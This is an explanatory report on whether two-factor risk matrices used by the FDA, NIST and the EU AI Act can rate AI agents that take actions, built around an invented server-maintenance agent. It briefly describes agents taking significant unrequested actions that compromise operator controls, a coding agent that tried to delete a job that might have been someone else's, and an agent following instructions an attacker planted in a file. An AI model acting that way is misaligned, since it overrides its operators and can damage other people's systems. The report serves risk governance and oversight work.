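# Can two-factor risk matrices capture the risks of AI agents that take actions?

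## Background on risk ratings and AI agents

A two-factor risk matrix is a table that combines two ratings, such as the likelihood and severity of a harm, into one risk level. Organisations use these tables for problems as different as terrorism, highway construction and climate change, as Cox (2008) notes in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* Regulators have extended the method to artificial intelligence (AI). The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and the European Union each describe the risk of an AI system using two factors.

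The method suits systems that supply information, such as a risk score that a doctor reads before choosing a treatment. An AI agent also takes actions, such as editing files, sending messages and changing databases, often with no person checking each step. Whether the same tables work for agents depends on what a risk rating is supposed to capture and on what an agent does.

### What risk is

A widely used definition comes from Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*. They split the question "what is the risk?" into three questions: what can happen, how likely is it, and what are the consequences if it does happen? One answer to all three is a triplet (s, p, x), where s is a scenario, p its probability and x the damage it does. The risk of a course of action is then the whole set of triplets:

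R = {(s₁, p₁, x₁), (s₂, p₂, x₂), …, (s_N, p_N, x_N)}

*The Words of Risk Analysis* (Kaplan, 1997) gives an example of a single line in such a list. The scenario is a fire or explosion with a likelihood of 0.01%. The consequences are $100,000 of damage, two injuries, environmental problems and a loss of reputation. As the example shows, x can include several kinds of damage. The list is never finished, because an analyst can always overlook a scenario. Kaplan and Garrick therefore add a last line for "other" scenarios, and estimate its probability from the fact that none of them has happened so far.

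Kaplan and Garrick find the common definition of risk as "probability times consequence" misleading and prefer "probability and consequence". Multiplication gives $100 for both a one-in-ten chance of losing $1,000 and a one-in-a-million chance of losing $100 million, yet a small firm could absorb the first loss and would not survive the second. To distinguish such cases, Kaplan and Garrick sort the scenarios by damage and add up the probabilities, starting from the worst. The resulting curve gives, for every level of damage, the probability of suffering at least that much. The average loss is a single number computed from the curve, and it leaves out much of the curve's information.

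They also separate risk from hazard, which they define as a source of danger. The ocean is a hazard. Crossing it in a rowboat carries a great risk, but crossing it on a large liner carries a small one because the liner is a safeguard. More safeguards reduce the risk but never eliminate it.

Finally, Kaplan and Garrick insist that risk analysis is meant to support a decision. People accept a risk only as part of an option, after weighing that option's benefits and costs against the alternatives. A risk rating should therefore help someone choose between options, and it is fair to judge a matrix by whether it does.

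### How to read a two-factor matrix

A risk matrix is a quick way to rate a list of scenarios. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Risk Matrices* describes the usual procedure. The designer puts likelihood on one axis and severity on the other, divides each axis into bands (typically three to eight), and assigns a risk level to every cell. The bands can be words, such as "remote" or "catastrophic", or ranges of numbers, such as a probability between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10,000 a year.

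The user of the matrix starts with a list of possible accidents. For each one, the user estimates the likelihood and severity from expert judgement, past records or detailed modelling, then finds the cell where the two bands cross and reads off the level. In one British defence standard, the levels run from class A, the most serious, to class D. A "remote" accident with "critical" consequences is in class C. If new evidence shows that the accident is "probable", it moves up to class A.

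The two axes need not be likelihood and severity. The International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), a group of national regulators, chose a different pair for medical software that does its job without being part of a hardware device. The matrix in IMDRF's *Software as a Medical Device* (2014) has three rows for the patient's situation and three columns for the weight of the software's information in the healthcare decision:

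| Patient's situation | Treat or diagnose | Drive care | Inform care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | IV | III | II |
| Serious | III | II | I |
| Not serious | II | I | I |

Category IV has the highest impact and category I the lowest. "Treat or diagnose" means someone will use the information to take immediate or near-term action. Information that "drives" care guides the next test or treatment, while information that "informs" care does not lead to immediate or near-term action. A situation is critical when accurate or timely diagnosis or treatment is vital to avoid death, long-term disability or another serious decline in health.

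IMDRF gives an example for each category. A program that analyses brain images of patients with acute stroke, to tell whether a blockage or bleeding caused the stroke, is in category IV because it diagnoses in a critical situation. A program that helps to plan radiation treatment for a tumour is also in the critical row, but it is one column to the right, in category III, because it aids a treatment that others carry out. A program that analyses heart-rate data to help a clinician diagnose an irregular heartbeat is in category II, and one that stores old blood pressure readings for later review is in category I.

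These two factors leave out a good deal of information. IMDRF first listed sixteen aspects that can raise or lower the danger to patients, including the patient's fragility, the quality of the clinical evidence and the user's ability to notice a wrong output. It then grouped into these factors the aspects that a manufacturer can state in a description of the product's intended use. Others, such as the transparency of the software's inputs, still matter for safety but don't affect the category.

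Organisations use risk ratings to decide how much checking a system needs. According to the UK Ministry of Defence, a matrix gives a coarse first sift early in a project, so that analysts spend their time on the most significant problems. Later, it can determine how senior a manager must review and accept each risk. The FDA's *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025), a draft guidance for drug makers, applies the same idea to AI models. It calls for oversight, testing and documentation "commensurate with the AI model risk", so a model with a high rating needs stricter tests and more paperwork than one with a low rating.

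The Ministry of Defence advises against relying on a matrix alone for complex or high-consequence issues, and Cox found little rigorous research on whether matrices improve decisions.

### Agents, action space and autonomy

An agent here means an AI model that runs in a loop with tools, so that it plans and takes actions over many steps. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, describes an agent as a large language model, which takes in text and produces text, surrounded by ordinary software. Part of that software, called the harness, turns the model's output into real actions and feeds the results back to the model. Another part, the scaffold, gives the model access to particular tools and services, and sometimes to a memory.

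The loop repeats three steps, which are planning, acting and observing the outcome. Suppose someone asks an agent to find out why a website is slow. The model writes a command to open a log file, the harness runs it, and the contents of the file go back to the model. If the log points to a full disk, the next command may list the largest files, and the one after that may delete some of them. Nobody wrote this sequence in advance, because each command depends on the result of the one before. Reid and colleagues use "planning" for output that people would associate with planning if a human had produced it, without claiming that there is human-like understanding behind it.

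The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), distinguishes two easily confused ways in which agents differ. An agent's *action space* is the set of actions it can take, which is determined by its tools and permissions. Its *autonomy* is how far the agent, rather than a person, decides which actions to take. Autonomy depends mainly on how detailed the agent's instructions are and how closely people are involved.

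IMDA illustrates the difference between autonomy and action space with a software engineering agent. A read-only agent can look through a company's files but cannot change them. One version needs a person's approval before it reads a specific file, while another searches and reads any file it needs to diagnose a problem. The second version has more autonomy but much the same action space, and neither can damage a file. An agent that can browse the web and modify files, with a person approving each step, has no more autonomy than the first version, but it can do far more harm if the person approves a bad step.

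Scales of autonomy are common. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) sets out one with four levels, adapted from work by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). At the lowest level, the system only makes recommendations. At the second, it acts once a person approves. At the third, it acts unless a person steps in, and at the highest, it acts with no human involvement. The scale does not describe which actions a system can take, so an agent that reschedules internal meetings and one that deletes customer accounts could both be at the highest level.

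IMDA connects the two properties to the two classic factors of risk, likelihood and impact. It lists autonomy among the things that affect likelihood, reasoning that a freer agent is less predictable. It lists the scope of an agent's actions, and whether anyone can reverse them, among the things that affect impact.

### Estimates and actions

The stroke program in IMDRF's category IV estimates whether a stroke was probably caused by a bleed or a blockage. The estimate affects the patient only through a doctor, who weighs it with the patient's symptoms and other tests and then orders a treatment. If the estimate is wrong, the doctor has some chance of noticing. Under IMDRF's definition, the user in a "serious" situation normally has enough time to detect an erroneous recommendation. IMDRF's framework also excludes software that drives or controls a hardware medical device. The FDA draft likewise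 deals with AI that produces "information or data" to support a decision.

An AI agent's output can itself be an action. If a chatbot writes a command that deletes a table of customer records, the user only has bad advice on the screen, but if an agent's model writes the same command and the harness runs it, the table is deleted. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026) makes the same distinction, saying that agentic systems "take consequential actions rather than only emitting predictions". Any check must therefore come before the action, for example through narrower permissions or a required approval, or afterwards, when someone discovers the damage and tries to undo it.

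The line between advising and acting is blurry in places. One of IMDRF's own examples, in category III, is a program that listens through a phone's microphone for interrupted breathing and sounds a tone to wake the sleeper. It does this without a clinician reviewing its output first. Conversely, an agent that must ask permission for every step works much like an adviser, as long as the person giving permission reads each request carefully. But the breathing monitor has a single action, which its makers chose and could test in advance, while a general-purpose agent with broad permissions can combine its tools in ways nobody has tried before, many times a day.

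### The operations agent

In an invented example, a company runs an agent, the *operations agent*, that maintains its servers and its production database, the live database that customers and staff depend on. The agent has write access to the database, so it can add, change and delete records. It can also restart servers and change their settings. Nobody approves its actions one by one.

The operations agent takes 50 consequential actions per working day, or 12,500 over a year of 250 working days. Consequential actions are those that change something, unlike reading a log or checking a setting. The *hazard per action*, the probability that a single action is harmful, is assumed to be 1 in 100,000 for this example. (Kaplan and Garrick use "hazard" differently, to mean a source of danger.) Real agents will have a higher or lower hazard per action, and it will vary with the task.

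Harmful actions can range from a needless restart that interrupts service for a few minutes to a wrong deletion that removes every customer's records. Nagaraj and Lee account for these differences by splitting the expected harm from an agent into the probability of a harmful action, the severity of the harm and the *blast radius*. For the operations agent, the blast radius is the number of records, accounts or systems, or the amount of money, that one action can affect.

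An overseer, who could be a regulator or the company's own risk manager, has to decide on what terms the operations agent may run. One of the case studies IMDA collected describes how Dayos, a Singapore firm, did this for an agent that handles its internal IT requests. Before the agent went live, Dayos scored each type of request on severity, reversibility and whether human oversight was feasible. The agent resolves password resets without an engineer, and a reviewer audits a sample every two weeks. For failed connections between systems, it proposes a repair that an engineer must approve. It does not handle production deployments or security changes. Dayos thus used its ratings to set the safeguards directly, although it scored three factors rather than two.

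The operations agent does the kind of work that Dayos reserves for its engineers. Its overseer could narrow its permissions, require approval for deletions, keep frequent backups, limit the number of changes it makes in an hour, or not let it run at all. Some of these measures are more burdensome than others, and they protect against different failures. If the overseer has rated the agent on two factors and found its cell in the matrix, is that enough information to choose the right safeguards?

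## How the FDA, NIST and the EU rate risk with two factors

The operations agent's overseer could borrow a pair of factors from any of three official schemes. The FDA combines a model's influence on a decision with the consequence of a wrong decision. NIST combines the likelihood of a harmful event with its impact. The EU's AI Act defines risk as the probability and severity of harm, but in practice it sorts most systems by their purpose and by whether they materially influence a decision. These similar-sounding pairs measure different things, so the same system can get a different rating under each.

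### The FDA's draft guidance

The FDA wrote its January 2025 draft for companies that use AI to produce evidence about the safety, effectiveness or quality of a drug. Such a company has to show that its model is credible, which means collecting evidence that the model performs well enough for a particular *context of use*. The context of use is the specific role and scope of the model in answering a stated question. The company works through seven steps:

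1. Define the question of interest.
2. Define the model's context of use.
3. Assess the model risk.
4. Plan how to establish the model's credibility.
5. Carry out the plan.
6. Document the results and any departures from the plan.
7. Decide whether the model is adequate for the context of use.

In steps 1 and 2, the company describes what it will model, how it will use the output, and whether it will also rely on other evidence, such as animal or clinical studies. Depending on the risk rating in step 3, the FDA may request anything from minimal information about the model's design, data, training and testing to full details and additional information.

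*Model risk*, in step 3, is the possibility that the model's output leads to a wrong decision and so to an adverse outcome. It has two factors. *Model influence* is how much the model's evidence contributes relative to the other evidence. *Decision consequence* is how significant the adverse outcome of a wrong decision would be. Model risk rises as either factor increases. The FDA sets no numerical thresholds and relies on the judgement of experts at the company and the agency.

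Two invented examples show how the rating works. Drug A can cause a life-threatening reaction. In earlier trials, every participant stayed under observation for 24 hours after a dose, although the data showed some were at low risk. The company now wants to use an AI model to predict each participant's risk from baseline characteristics and laboratory values, so that low-risk participants can go home. The model's prediction alone determines who stays, so its influence is high. The consequence is also high, because a participant wrongly sent home could have the reaction far from proper treatment. The model risk is therefore high.

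Drug B is an injectable drug in multidose vials. An AI system analyses images of every vial to check the fill level. A wrong volume could lead to medication errors, so the decision consequence is high. But the manufacturer also measures the volume in a representative sample of vials from each batch before release. Because of this separate check, the FDA rates the model's influence as low and the model risk as medium.

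The low rating for Drug B fits faults that affect many vials better than it fits isolated errors. Measuring a sample would probably reveal a widespread fault, such as a filling machine that has drifted out of adjustment. It would rarely catch a single misfilled vial, so the AI system is almost the only check for that kind of error. If the manufacturer measured 20 vials from a batch of 10,000, the sample would have only a 0.2% chance of including the misfilled one.

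The FDA stresses that the company determines the two ratings independently. It explains in a footnote that decision consequence depends on the question of interest but not on the context of use. For example, mistaking a high-risk participant for a low-risk one is equally serious whether a model, a doctor or both made the mistake. In the same footnote, the FDA recommends that companies consider both the severity and the probability of the adverse outcome. Decision consequence therefore already combines two estimates, although it appears in the matrix as one.

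It helps to write out the chain from a model's error to a patient's injury. This formula is not in the FDA's draft, but it shows which parts of the chain the two factors cover:

expected harm = e × i × q × s

Here e is the probability that the model's output is wrong, i is the probability that a wrong output leads to a wrong decision, q is the probability that the wrong decision causes harm, and s is the severity of that harm. Model influence corresponds roughly to i, and decision consequence covers q and s. Neither factor covers e, so a model that errs once in ten cases has the same model risk as one that errs once in ten thousand if both play the same role in the same decision.

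This omission makes sense because a company rates its model in step 3 to find out how much testing the model needs, and it cannot know the error rate until it has done that testing. But this means the rating measures how much depends on the model being right. An overseer would be wrong to read "medium" as an estimate of how likely the operations agent is to do damage.

A company can also change the rating without changing the model. If the model is not credible enough in step 7, the company can add other kinds of evidence, which lowers the model's influence. The other options the FDA lists are to test more rigorously or add development data, put controls in place, change the modelling approach, or reject or revise the context of use.

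Two limits on the draft's scope matter for agents. First, it excludes cybersecurity risk, which the FDA asks companies to consider separately. If an attacker planted false instructions in a file and an agent followed them, the FDA's model risk would not include the resulting damage. Second, the draft excludes AI that only makes a company's operations more efficient, such as by handling internal workflows, if it doesn't affect patient safety, drug quality or the reliability of study results. A drug company's operations agent might therefore need no rating, unless the database it maintained held trial data or manufacturing records.

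### The origin of influence and consequence

The FDA took its two factors, along with the other key concepts of steps 1 to 3, from V&V 40, a standard that the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) published in 2018 for computer models of medical devices. The FDA notes that ASME developed the standard for physics-based models. Such a model might calculate the stresses in an artificial hip. An engineer compares the calculated stresses with measurements from a test bench, and it is natural to ask how much the final decision depends on the calculation.

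NASA had used much the same pair ten years earlier, in its *Standard for Models and Simulations* (2008). It developed the standard after the loss of the space shuttle Columbia in 2003. During Columbia's last flight, engineers used a tool calibrated on much smaller debris to estimate the damage from a piece of foam. The standard includes a matrix for rating how much a simulation's results influence a decision, from negligible to controlling, and how bad the consequences of the decision could be, from negligible to catastrophic. NASA uses the rating to find the simulations that deserve the most scrutiny.

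In all three settings, someone consults a model and then decides, and other evidence may be available. The Columbia accident board found that engineers requested images of the shuttle's wing during the flight but managers did not pursue the requests. Drug B's manufacturer measures a sample of vials from each batch. Rating influence means comparing the model with this other evidence, so it is easiest when other evidence exists and a person weighs it.

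### NIST's likelihood and impact

NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2023) is a voluntary guide for organisations that build or use AI. The framework defines risk as a composite of an event's probability and the magnitude of its consequences, which can be good or bad. For a bad event, the two factors are its likelihood and the size of the harm.

Likelihood and impact cover the part of the chain that the FDA leaves to later testing. If tests show that a system makes fewer errors than its developer feared, the likelihood of harm falls and so does the risk. The two factors also apply when there is no decision-maker. If an agent changes a setting and a server crashes, the crash has a likelihood and an impact even if nobody asked the agent a question.

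NIST asks organisations to document the likelihood and magnitude of each impact, and to use them in deciding which risks to treat first. It does not prescribe how much risk is acceptable. It also warns that AI risks are hard to measure. Few reliable metrics are widely accepted, and laboratory results may differ from those in real use. A company that buys a model may measure risk differently from the company that developed it. Some risks emerge only after release, and some systems are too opaque for anyone to trace the cause of a failure. NIST adds that being unable to measure a risk does not mean the risk is high or low.

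The framework contains no matrix. For one, an organisation can turn to NIST's older *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments* (2012), a cybersecurity guide better known as SP 800-30. Its table combines five levels of likelihood with five levels of impact:

| Likelihood | Very low impact | Low impact | Moderate impact | High impact | Very high impact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very high | Very low | Low | Moderate | High | Very high |
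| High | Very low | Low | Moderate | High | Very high |
| Moderate | Very low | Low | Moderate | Moderate | High |
| Low | Very low | Low | Low | Low | Moderate |
| Very low | Very low | Very low | Very low | Low | Low |

In SP 800-30, likelihood means the chance that an event occurs and does harm. The user estimates these two parts separately and then combines them in another table. For accidents and errors, SP 800-30 also gives frequencies. "Very low" means less than once in ten years, "low" means between once in ten years and once a year, "moderate" means 1 to 10 times a year, "high" means 10 to 100 times a year, and "very high" means more than 100 times a year.

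The operations agent takes 12,500 consequential actions a year, each with an assumed 1 in 100,000 chance of being harmful. That averages 0.125 harmful actions a year, or one every eight years, so the likelihood is "low". If a harmful action would have a "high" impact, which SP 800-30 describes as a severe or catastrophic effect, the table gives a low risk. If the impact would be "very high", meaning several such effects, the risk is moderate.

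To get this answer, the overseer has to treat every harmful action as the same kind of event, although some are far worse than others. The overseer could instead rate each kind of mistake separately, as SP 800-30 allows, but would then need a hazard for each. For a real agent with a short record, an overseer estimating the hazard of a rare kind of mistake would face the measurement problems NIST describes.

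SP 800-30 covers attacks as well as accidents. A NIST assessment would list the planted file, which falls outside the FDA's model risk, as a separate entry, with a likelihood that depends on how capable and motivated the attackers are.

### The EU's list of uses

Article 3(2) of the AI Act defines risk almost as NIST does, as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. But EU lawmakers decided in advance which categories of products and uses are "high-risk", so a company does not estimate probability or severity to find out whether its system qualifies.

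A system can be high-risk in two ways. It may be a product, or a safety component of one, that EU product law already requires an outside body to assess. Or it may have one of the uses listed in Annex III of the Act. The annex covers eight areas:

- biometrics;
- critical infrastructure;
- education and vocational training;
- employment and the management of workers;
- essential private and public services;
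- law enforcement;
- migration, asylum and border control;
- the administration of justice and democratic processes.

Only specific uses within each area count as high-risk. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) gives the example of credit scoring, where the list includes systems that evaluate people's creditworthiness but not systems that evaluate companies from their balance sheets, provided that these do not assess anyone's personal finances. The provider does not compare the losses that a wrong score could cause, even though a company with a thousand employees could lose more than one person seeking a loan.

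The classification depends on the system's *intended purpose*, the use its provider (the company that develops or markets it) describes in its instructions, advertising and technical documents. Keeping an ordinary company's servers and database running is not an Annex III use, so the operations agent would not be high-risk, no matter how many records it could delete. If the company also had the agent rank job applicants, it would fall under the employment heading. It could also count as high-risk if it served as a safety component in the operation of critical digital infrastructure or the water supply.

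The provider's wording can also bring an agent into the high-risk category. If a provider markets its system for a broad range of uses and does not consistently exclude the high-risk ones, the European Commission would count those uses as part of the system's intended purpose. A disclaimer in the terms of service is not enough if the advertising promotes those uses. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) reads this as a presumption that broadly marketed systems are high-risk, and warns that providers may find it hard to rebut. An operations agent sold "for any business task" might be high-risk even if a near-identical one sold "for database maintenance" is not.

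### The four exceptions

Influence enters the EU's scheme through Article 6(3). A system with an Annex III use is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm, "including by not materially influencing the outcome of decision making". The European Commission takes this to mean that the system has no effect on the substance of a decision, and thereby on its outcome, whether a person or a machine makes it. The Act lists four kinds of task that meet the condition. The Commission's draft guidelines include examples of what does and does not qualify:

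| Exception | Can qualify | Does not qualify |
|---|---|---|
| A narrow procedural task | Sorting school applications by the level applied for | Labelling documents as "useful" or "less useful" to the assessor |
| Improving the result of completed human work | Flagging contradictions in a finished text | Replacing a person's plan with a substantially different one |
| Detecting patterns in past decisions, or departures from them | Comparing completed eligibility checks for quality assurance | Proposing outcomes for live cases |
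| A preparatory task | Finding the legal provisions relevant to a benefits claim | Recommending a decision on that claim |

The provider decides for itself whether an exception applies. There is no separate assessment of how much risk remains. A system can never use an exception if it profiles people, which means using personal data to evaluate things such as their work performance or behaviour.

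The EU therefore rates risk with two yes-or-no factors, whether a system has a listed use and whether it materially influences a decision. Leaving aside the rule on profiling, a system is high-risk if both are true. The first factor largely corresponds to "consequence" in the FDA's matrix, because lawmakers listed the uses where they expected mistakes to harm people most. But the FDA rates influence by the share of the evidence that comes from the model, while the EU considers only whether the system affects the substance of the decision at all.

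The FDA and the EU treat added human checks differently. In Drug B's case, independent measurements reduced the model's influence to low, when it would presumably have been high without them. The European Commission says that human involvement doesn't affect whether a system has a listed use. It can help a provider show that one of the exceptions applies, but a provider cannot make a system "low risk" just by requiring a person to take part. If a system recommends which applicants to hire and a manager reviews every recommendation, the FDA's method could justify a lower rating. Under the draft EU guidelines, the system would stay high-risk because a specific recommendation plays a decisive role in the decision.

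The draft guidelines also cover systems made of several parts. For example, one agent might collect job applications, another extract the candidates' qualifications and a third rank the candidates. The first two may look like procedural tools, but the European Commission would assess all three together if they jointly serve a listed purpose. It names agentic AI systems as a case where this applies. A developer therefore could not avoid the high-risk category by splitting one decision among many small agents, though a part that is genuinely separable and does not shape the decision could still qualify for an exception.

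When the Commission considers adding a use to Annex III, Article 7 of the Act requires it to look beyond the two questions and take into account how autonomously the system acts, whether a person can override it, how many people it could harm and how easily someone can correct or reverse the outcome. These properties matter a great deal for the operations agent, but a provider does not consider them when classifying a particular agent.

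### Legal status in late 2026

None of the three schemes yet imposes legal duties on a company because of its AI system's rating. The FDA still describes its guidance as a draft on its web page *Artificial Intelligence for Drug Development*, and its list of drug guidances issued from January to October 2026 includes no final version. Even a final version would contain recommendations, not legal requirements.

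Rating models by influence and consequence is nevertheless established in drug regulation. On 3 June 2026, the FDA issued the final version of M15, an international guideline on the use of quantitative models in drug development. Its 2024 draft used model influence and the consequence of a wrong decision to assess model risk. In January 2026, the FDA (2026) and the European Medicines Agency had also published ten common principles for using AI to generate evidence about drugs.

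NIST's framework remains voluntary, and NIST is at an early stage in its work on agents. In February 2026 it began a programme to support industry standards, open-source protocols and research on agent security and identity (ANSI, *NIST Launches AI Agent Standards Initiative*, 2026). In November it published a draft on attacks against agentic systems and how to counter them, with comments due by 18 December (NIST bulletin, 2026).

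Of these documents, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), by NIST, the NSA and CISA, covers agents going wrong in the most detail. "Super intelligence" is the term US agencies now use for AI, and the NSA and CISA are the government's signals intelligence and cybersecurity agencies. The document sets out ten voluntary practices, mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents. They include limiting an agent's access to what its task requires and building ways to stop it quickly.

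NIST, NSA and CISA define a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody told it to take and that compromise the operator's controls. An incident's severity depends on factors such as what the agent did and how much it affected internal or external systems. The agencies ask organisations to establish severity scores, but they list incident scoring as an area for future work, so NIST does not yet have a rating method designed for agents.

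The AI Act is binding law, but its high-risk duties do not apply yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. According to the law firm VdA, the duties will apply from 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, including those with Annex III uses, and from 2 August 2028 for systems built into products. The Omnibus did not change the definition of risk or the four exceptions.

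It did change the definition of a safety component. A system used only for purposes such as automation or service efficiency, with no effect on safety, no longer counts as one, but a system whose failure would endanger health and safety still does. An agent that maintains a water company's billing database would therefore probably fall outside the definition, while an agent that controls water treatment equipment could fall within it.

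The European Parliament and Council also kept an exemption for older systems. A high-risk system already on the market when the duties begin is covered only if its design changes significantly afterwards, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. An agent's provider may replace the underlying model or add a new tool every few months, so it will matter which of these changes count as significant. The Commission's guidelines on classification, published as a draft in May, are not binding. The compliance company Secure Privacy reports that the Commission plans to adopt a final version by the end of 2026.

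### Three pairs with shared assumptions

The following table compares the factors and how each scheme applies them.

| | FDA draft | NIST | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| First factor | Model influence, relative to other evidence | Likelihood of a harmful event | Whether the intended purpose is a listed use |
| Second factor | Decision consequence | Impact of the event | Whether the system materially influences a decision |
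| What the user rates | A model in one context of use | An event | A system with an intended purpose |
| Result | Low to high | Very low to very high | High-risk or not |
| Effect of a human check | Can lower influence | Can lower likelihood or impact | Matters only for the exceptions |

The table's EU column shows the questions a provider answers about an Annex III use. The Act formally defines risk in terms of probability and severity, and that definition would belong in NIST's column.

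Despite these differences, the schemes share three assumptions. One is that somebody can state in advance what the system is for. The FDA requires a question of interest, the EU requires an intended purpose, and NIST asks organisations to establish the context in which they will use a system before they measure its risks. Checking the volume of vials is a clear purpose, but the operations agent's purpose of keeping the company's systems running covers restarting a server, rewriting a configuration file and deleting old records, and the agent chooses among these as it works. The EU partly anticipates this problem by treating broadly marketed systems as high-risk, and the AI Act has separate rules for the general-purpose models on which such agents run.

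The schemes also assume a bounded decision or event. In the FDA's examples, a participant goes home or stays, and a vial passes or fails. The EU's exceptions concern a system's effect on the outcome of a decision, such as whether to grant a benefit. NIST's "event" is more flexible, but the person filling in the table still has to name it. The control incidents that NIST, NSA and CISA describe are hard to name beforehand because they are actions nobody asked for. An agent may also do harm through a sequence of steps that would not be serious on their own, such as changing a backup setting on Monday and deleting a table on Thursday.

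Finally, each scheme rates one system at a time. The draft EU guidelines combine several agents that work towards the same purpose, but then treat the combination as a single system. NIST goes somewhat further for technology risks in general. Its draft *Enterprise Impact of Information and Communications Technology Risk* (Witte, 2026) recommends that an organisation combine the risks recorded for its separate systems into one profile. From that profile, a company could see that five of its own departments rely on the same agent, but not that thousands of other firms had given agents built on the same model write access to their databases.

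## What "influence" means when the system acts by itself

To use the FDA's matrix, the operations agent's overseer would have to rate model influence. But nobody weighs the agent's evidence against other evidence before a record disappears. The agent settles on deleting the record and then deletes it. This suggests an argument that influence is the wrong thing to rate in an agent:

1. Influence is a share of the evidence for a question that someone fixed in advance.
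2. An agent with a goal chooses its own questions and steps.
3. So either nobody can state the agent's share, or the share is "high" for every agent. The matrix then shrinks to one column, and influence no longer tells agents apart.

The argument applies mainly to the FDA's two factors. It also weakens the EU's test of whether a system materially influences a decision, since an agent that makes a decision and carries it out obviously does. It does not affect NIST's likelihood and impact, which don't require a decision-maker.

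### From a fixed question to a goal

To measure a model's influence as a share, we have to know what it is a share of. For Drug A, the model answers the same question about every participant, so the FDA can see that the model is the "sole determinant" of the answer.

The operations agent has a goal instead. If a full disk is slowing down the company's website, the agent may have to decide whether any program still needs the largest file. A wrong answer could take the website offline, but no context of use would mention this question, because it arises only after the agent looks at the disk.

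Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a small case of this kind, adapted from the company's internal incident log. A user told a coding agent to "cancel my job". The agent searched a computing cluster, picked the job with the closest matching name and tried to delete it. The user decided to cancel a job, but the agent alone chose which one, and it could have picked someone else's.

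An agent also gathers most of the "other" evidence. Server logs and backup records exist independently of the model, so an assessor might count them as separate evidence and lower the influence rating, even though the operations agent chooses which logs to open and how to interpret them. If the agent misreads a log, there may be nobody else who has read it. By contrast, Drug B's manufacturer measures its sample of vials whatever the AI system reports.

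The argument applies only to agents in which the model defines the workflow, meaning the sequence of actions, as it does in the operations agent. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2026) ranks systems by who defines the workflow. A simple chatbot has no complex workflow. In a more flexible system, the developer fixes the workflow, and in the most flexible, the model determines it while working. If the developer has fixed the workflow, the company can list the questions the model will answer and rate the model's influence on each.

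The influence rating is supposed to determine how much testing such an agent needs before anyone uses it. An assessor can't rate the operations agent's influence on every question separately by then, because the questions behind its 12,500 consequential actions a year become known only as it works.

Alternatively, the assessor could treat the goal as a single question, such as "What should we do to keep our systems running?" The agent alone determines the answer, as the model does for Drug A, so its influence is high. But an agent that tidies one employee's calendar also has high influence. Both ratings are accurate, but an overseer can then distinguish the two agents only by decision consequence, which reduces the matrix to one factor.

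### Four agents compared

Not every agent has "high" influence, as four invented cases show. A research agent can search a company's sales records and write reports for a manager, but cannot change anything. A supervised agent can propose any change to the servers, but must wait for a person to approve each one. A restart agent can restart one server whenever it judges this necessary, and has no other permissions. The fourth is the operations agent.

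| Agent | What it can change without a person | Model influence |
|---|---|---|
| Research agent | Nothing | Low to high, depending on the manager's other evidence |
| Supervised agent | Nothing | Low to high, depending on what the approver checks |
| Restart agent | Whether one server is running | High |
| Operations agent | All servers and the production database | High |

Influence works well as a risk factor for the research agent. The agent chooses its own searches and may overlook something important, but the manager has a definite question, such as which product to discontinue. The manager can also compare the report with customer interviews or last year's accounts, but if the report is the only evidence, its influence is high.

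The supervised agent asks a person to approve each command. Its influence depends on what that person knows apart from the agent's explanation. The agent has less influence over a deletion when an engineer checks that a backup exists before approving it than when the engineer relies only on the agent's statement that "this file is no longer needed." The same software can therefore have low influence on one team and high influence on another.

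The restart agent and the operations agent get the same rating, although the worst the restart agent can do is interrupt one service. The two agents differ in their action space, which influence does not measure.

Evidence from real agents also suggests that independence and danger are different properties. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a Claude model scored 998,481 individual uses of tools by customers' agents on separate 1-to-10 scales for autonomy and risk. Routine checks of whether computer systems were working averaged 8.0 for autonomy and 1.1 for risk. Moving containers of reactive chemicals in laboratories averaged 2.9 for autonomy and 4.8 for risk. Anthropic treats the scores as comparative, not precise, and some of the actions may have been simulated.

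Defenders of the influence factor reply that requiring human approval turns an agent back into an adviser, and that narrow permissions limit how much an agent can influence.

### Does human approval lower influence?

A person's approval can lower the system's influence only if they actually review the action and bring some knowledge of their own. Anthropic has published figures on both points, mostly for Claude Code, its coding agent.

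In the autonomy study, which covers late 2025 and early 2026, 73% of customers' tool calls appeared to have a person in the loop. The true figure is probably lower, because the model that classified the calls sometimes detected human involvement where there was none. People were involved in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but only 67% on complex tasks, such as writing a compiler. Anthropic suggests that approving each step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows.

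People also approve actions manually less often as they gain experience. Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. But experienced users interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users, where a turn is the stretch of work from when the agent starts until it stops. Anthropic concludes that experienced users still oversee the agent, but do so by watching it and stepping in when something goes wrong.

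Watching an agent and interrupting it when necessary may be a sensible way to supervise it, but this does not lower the agent's influence. Someone who interrupts a command after it has started contributed no evidence to the decision to run it. Watching improves *recoverability*, the probability that someone detects a harmful action in time and undoes it.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests, up from 93% in the company's earlier article. This alone does not prove that people are careless. If one action in 100,000 is harmful, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.999% of requests. The stronger evidence is that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents, which suggests that they read plans more closely than single commands, though some may simply prefer a different approach.

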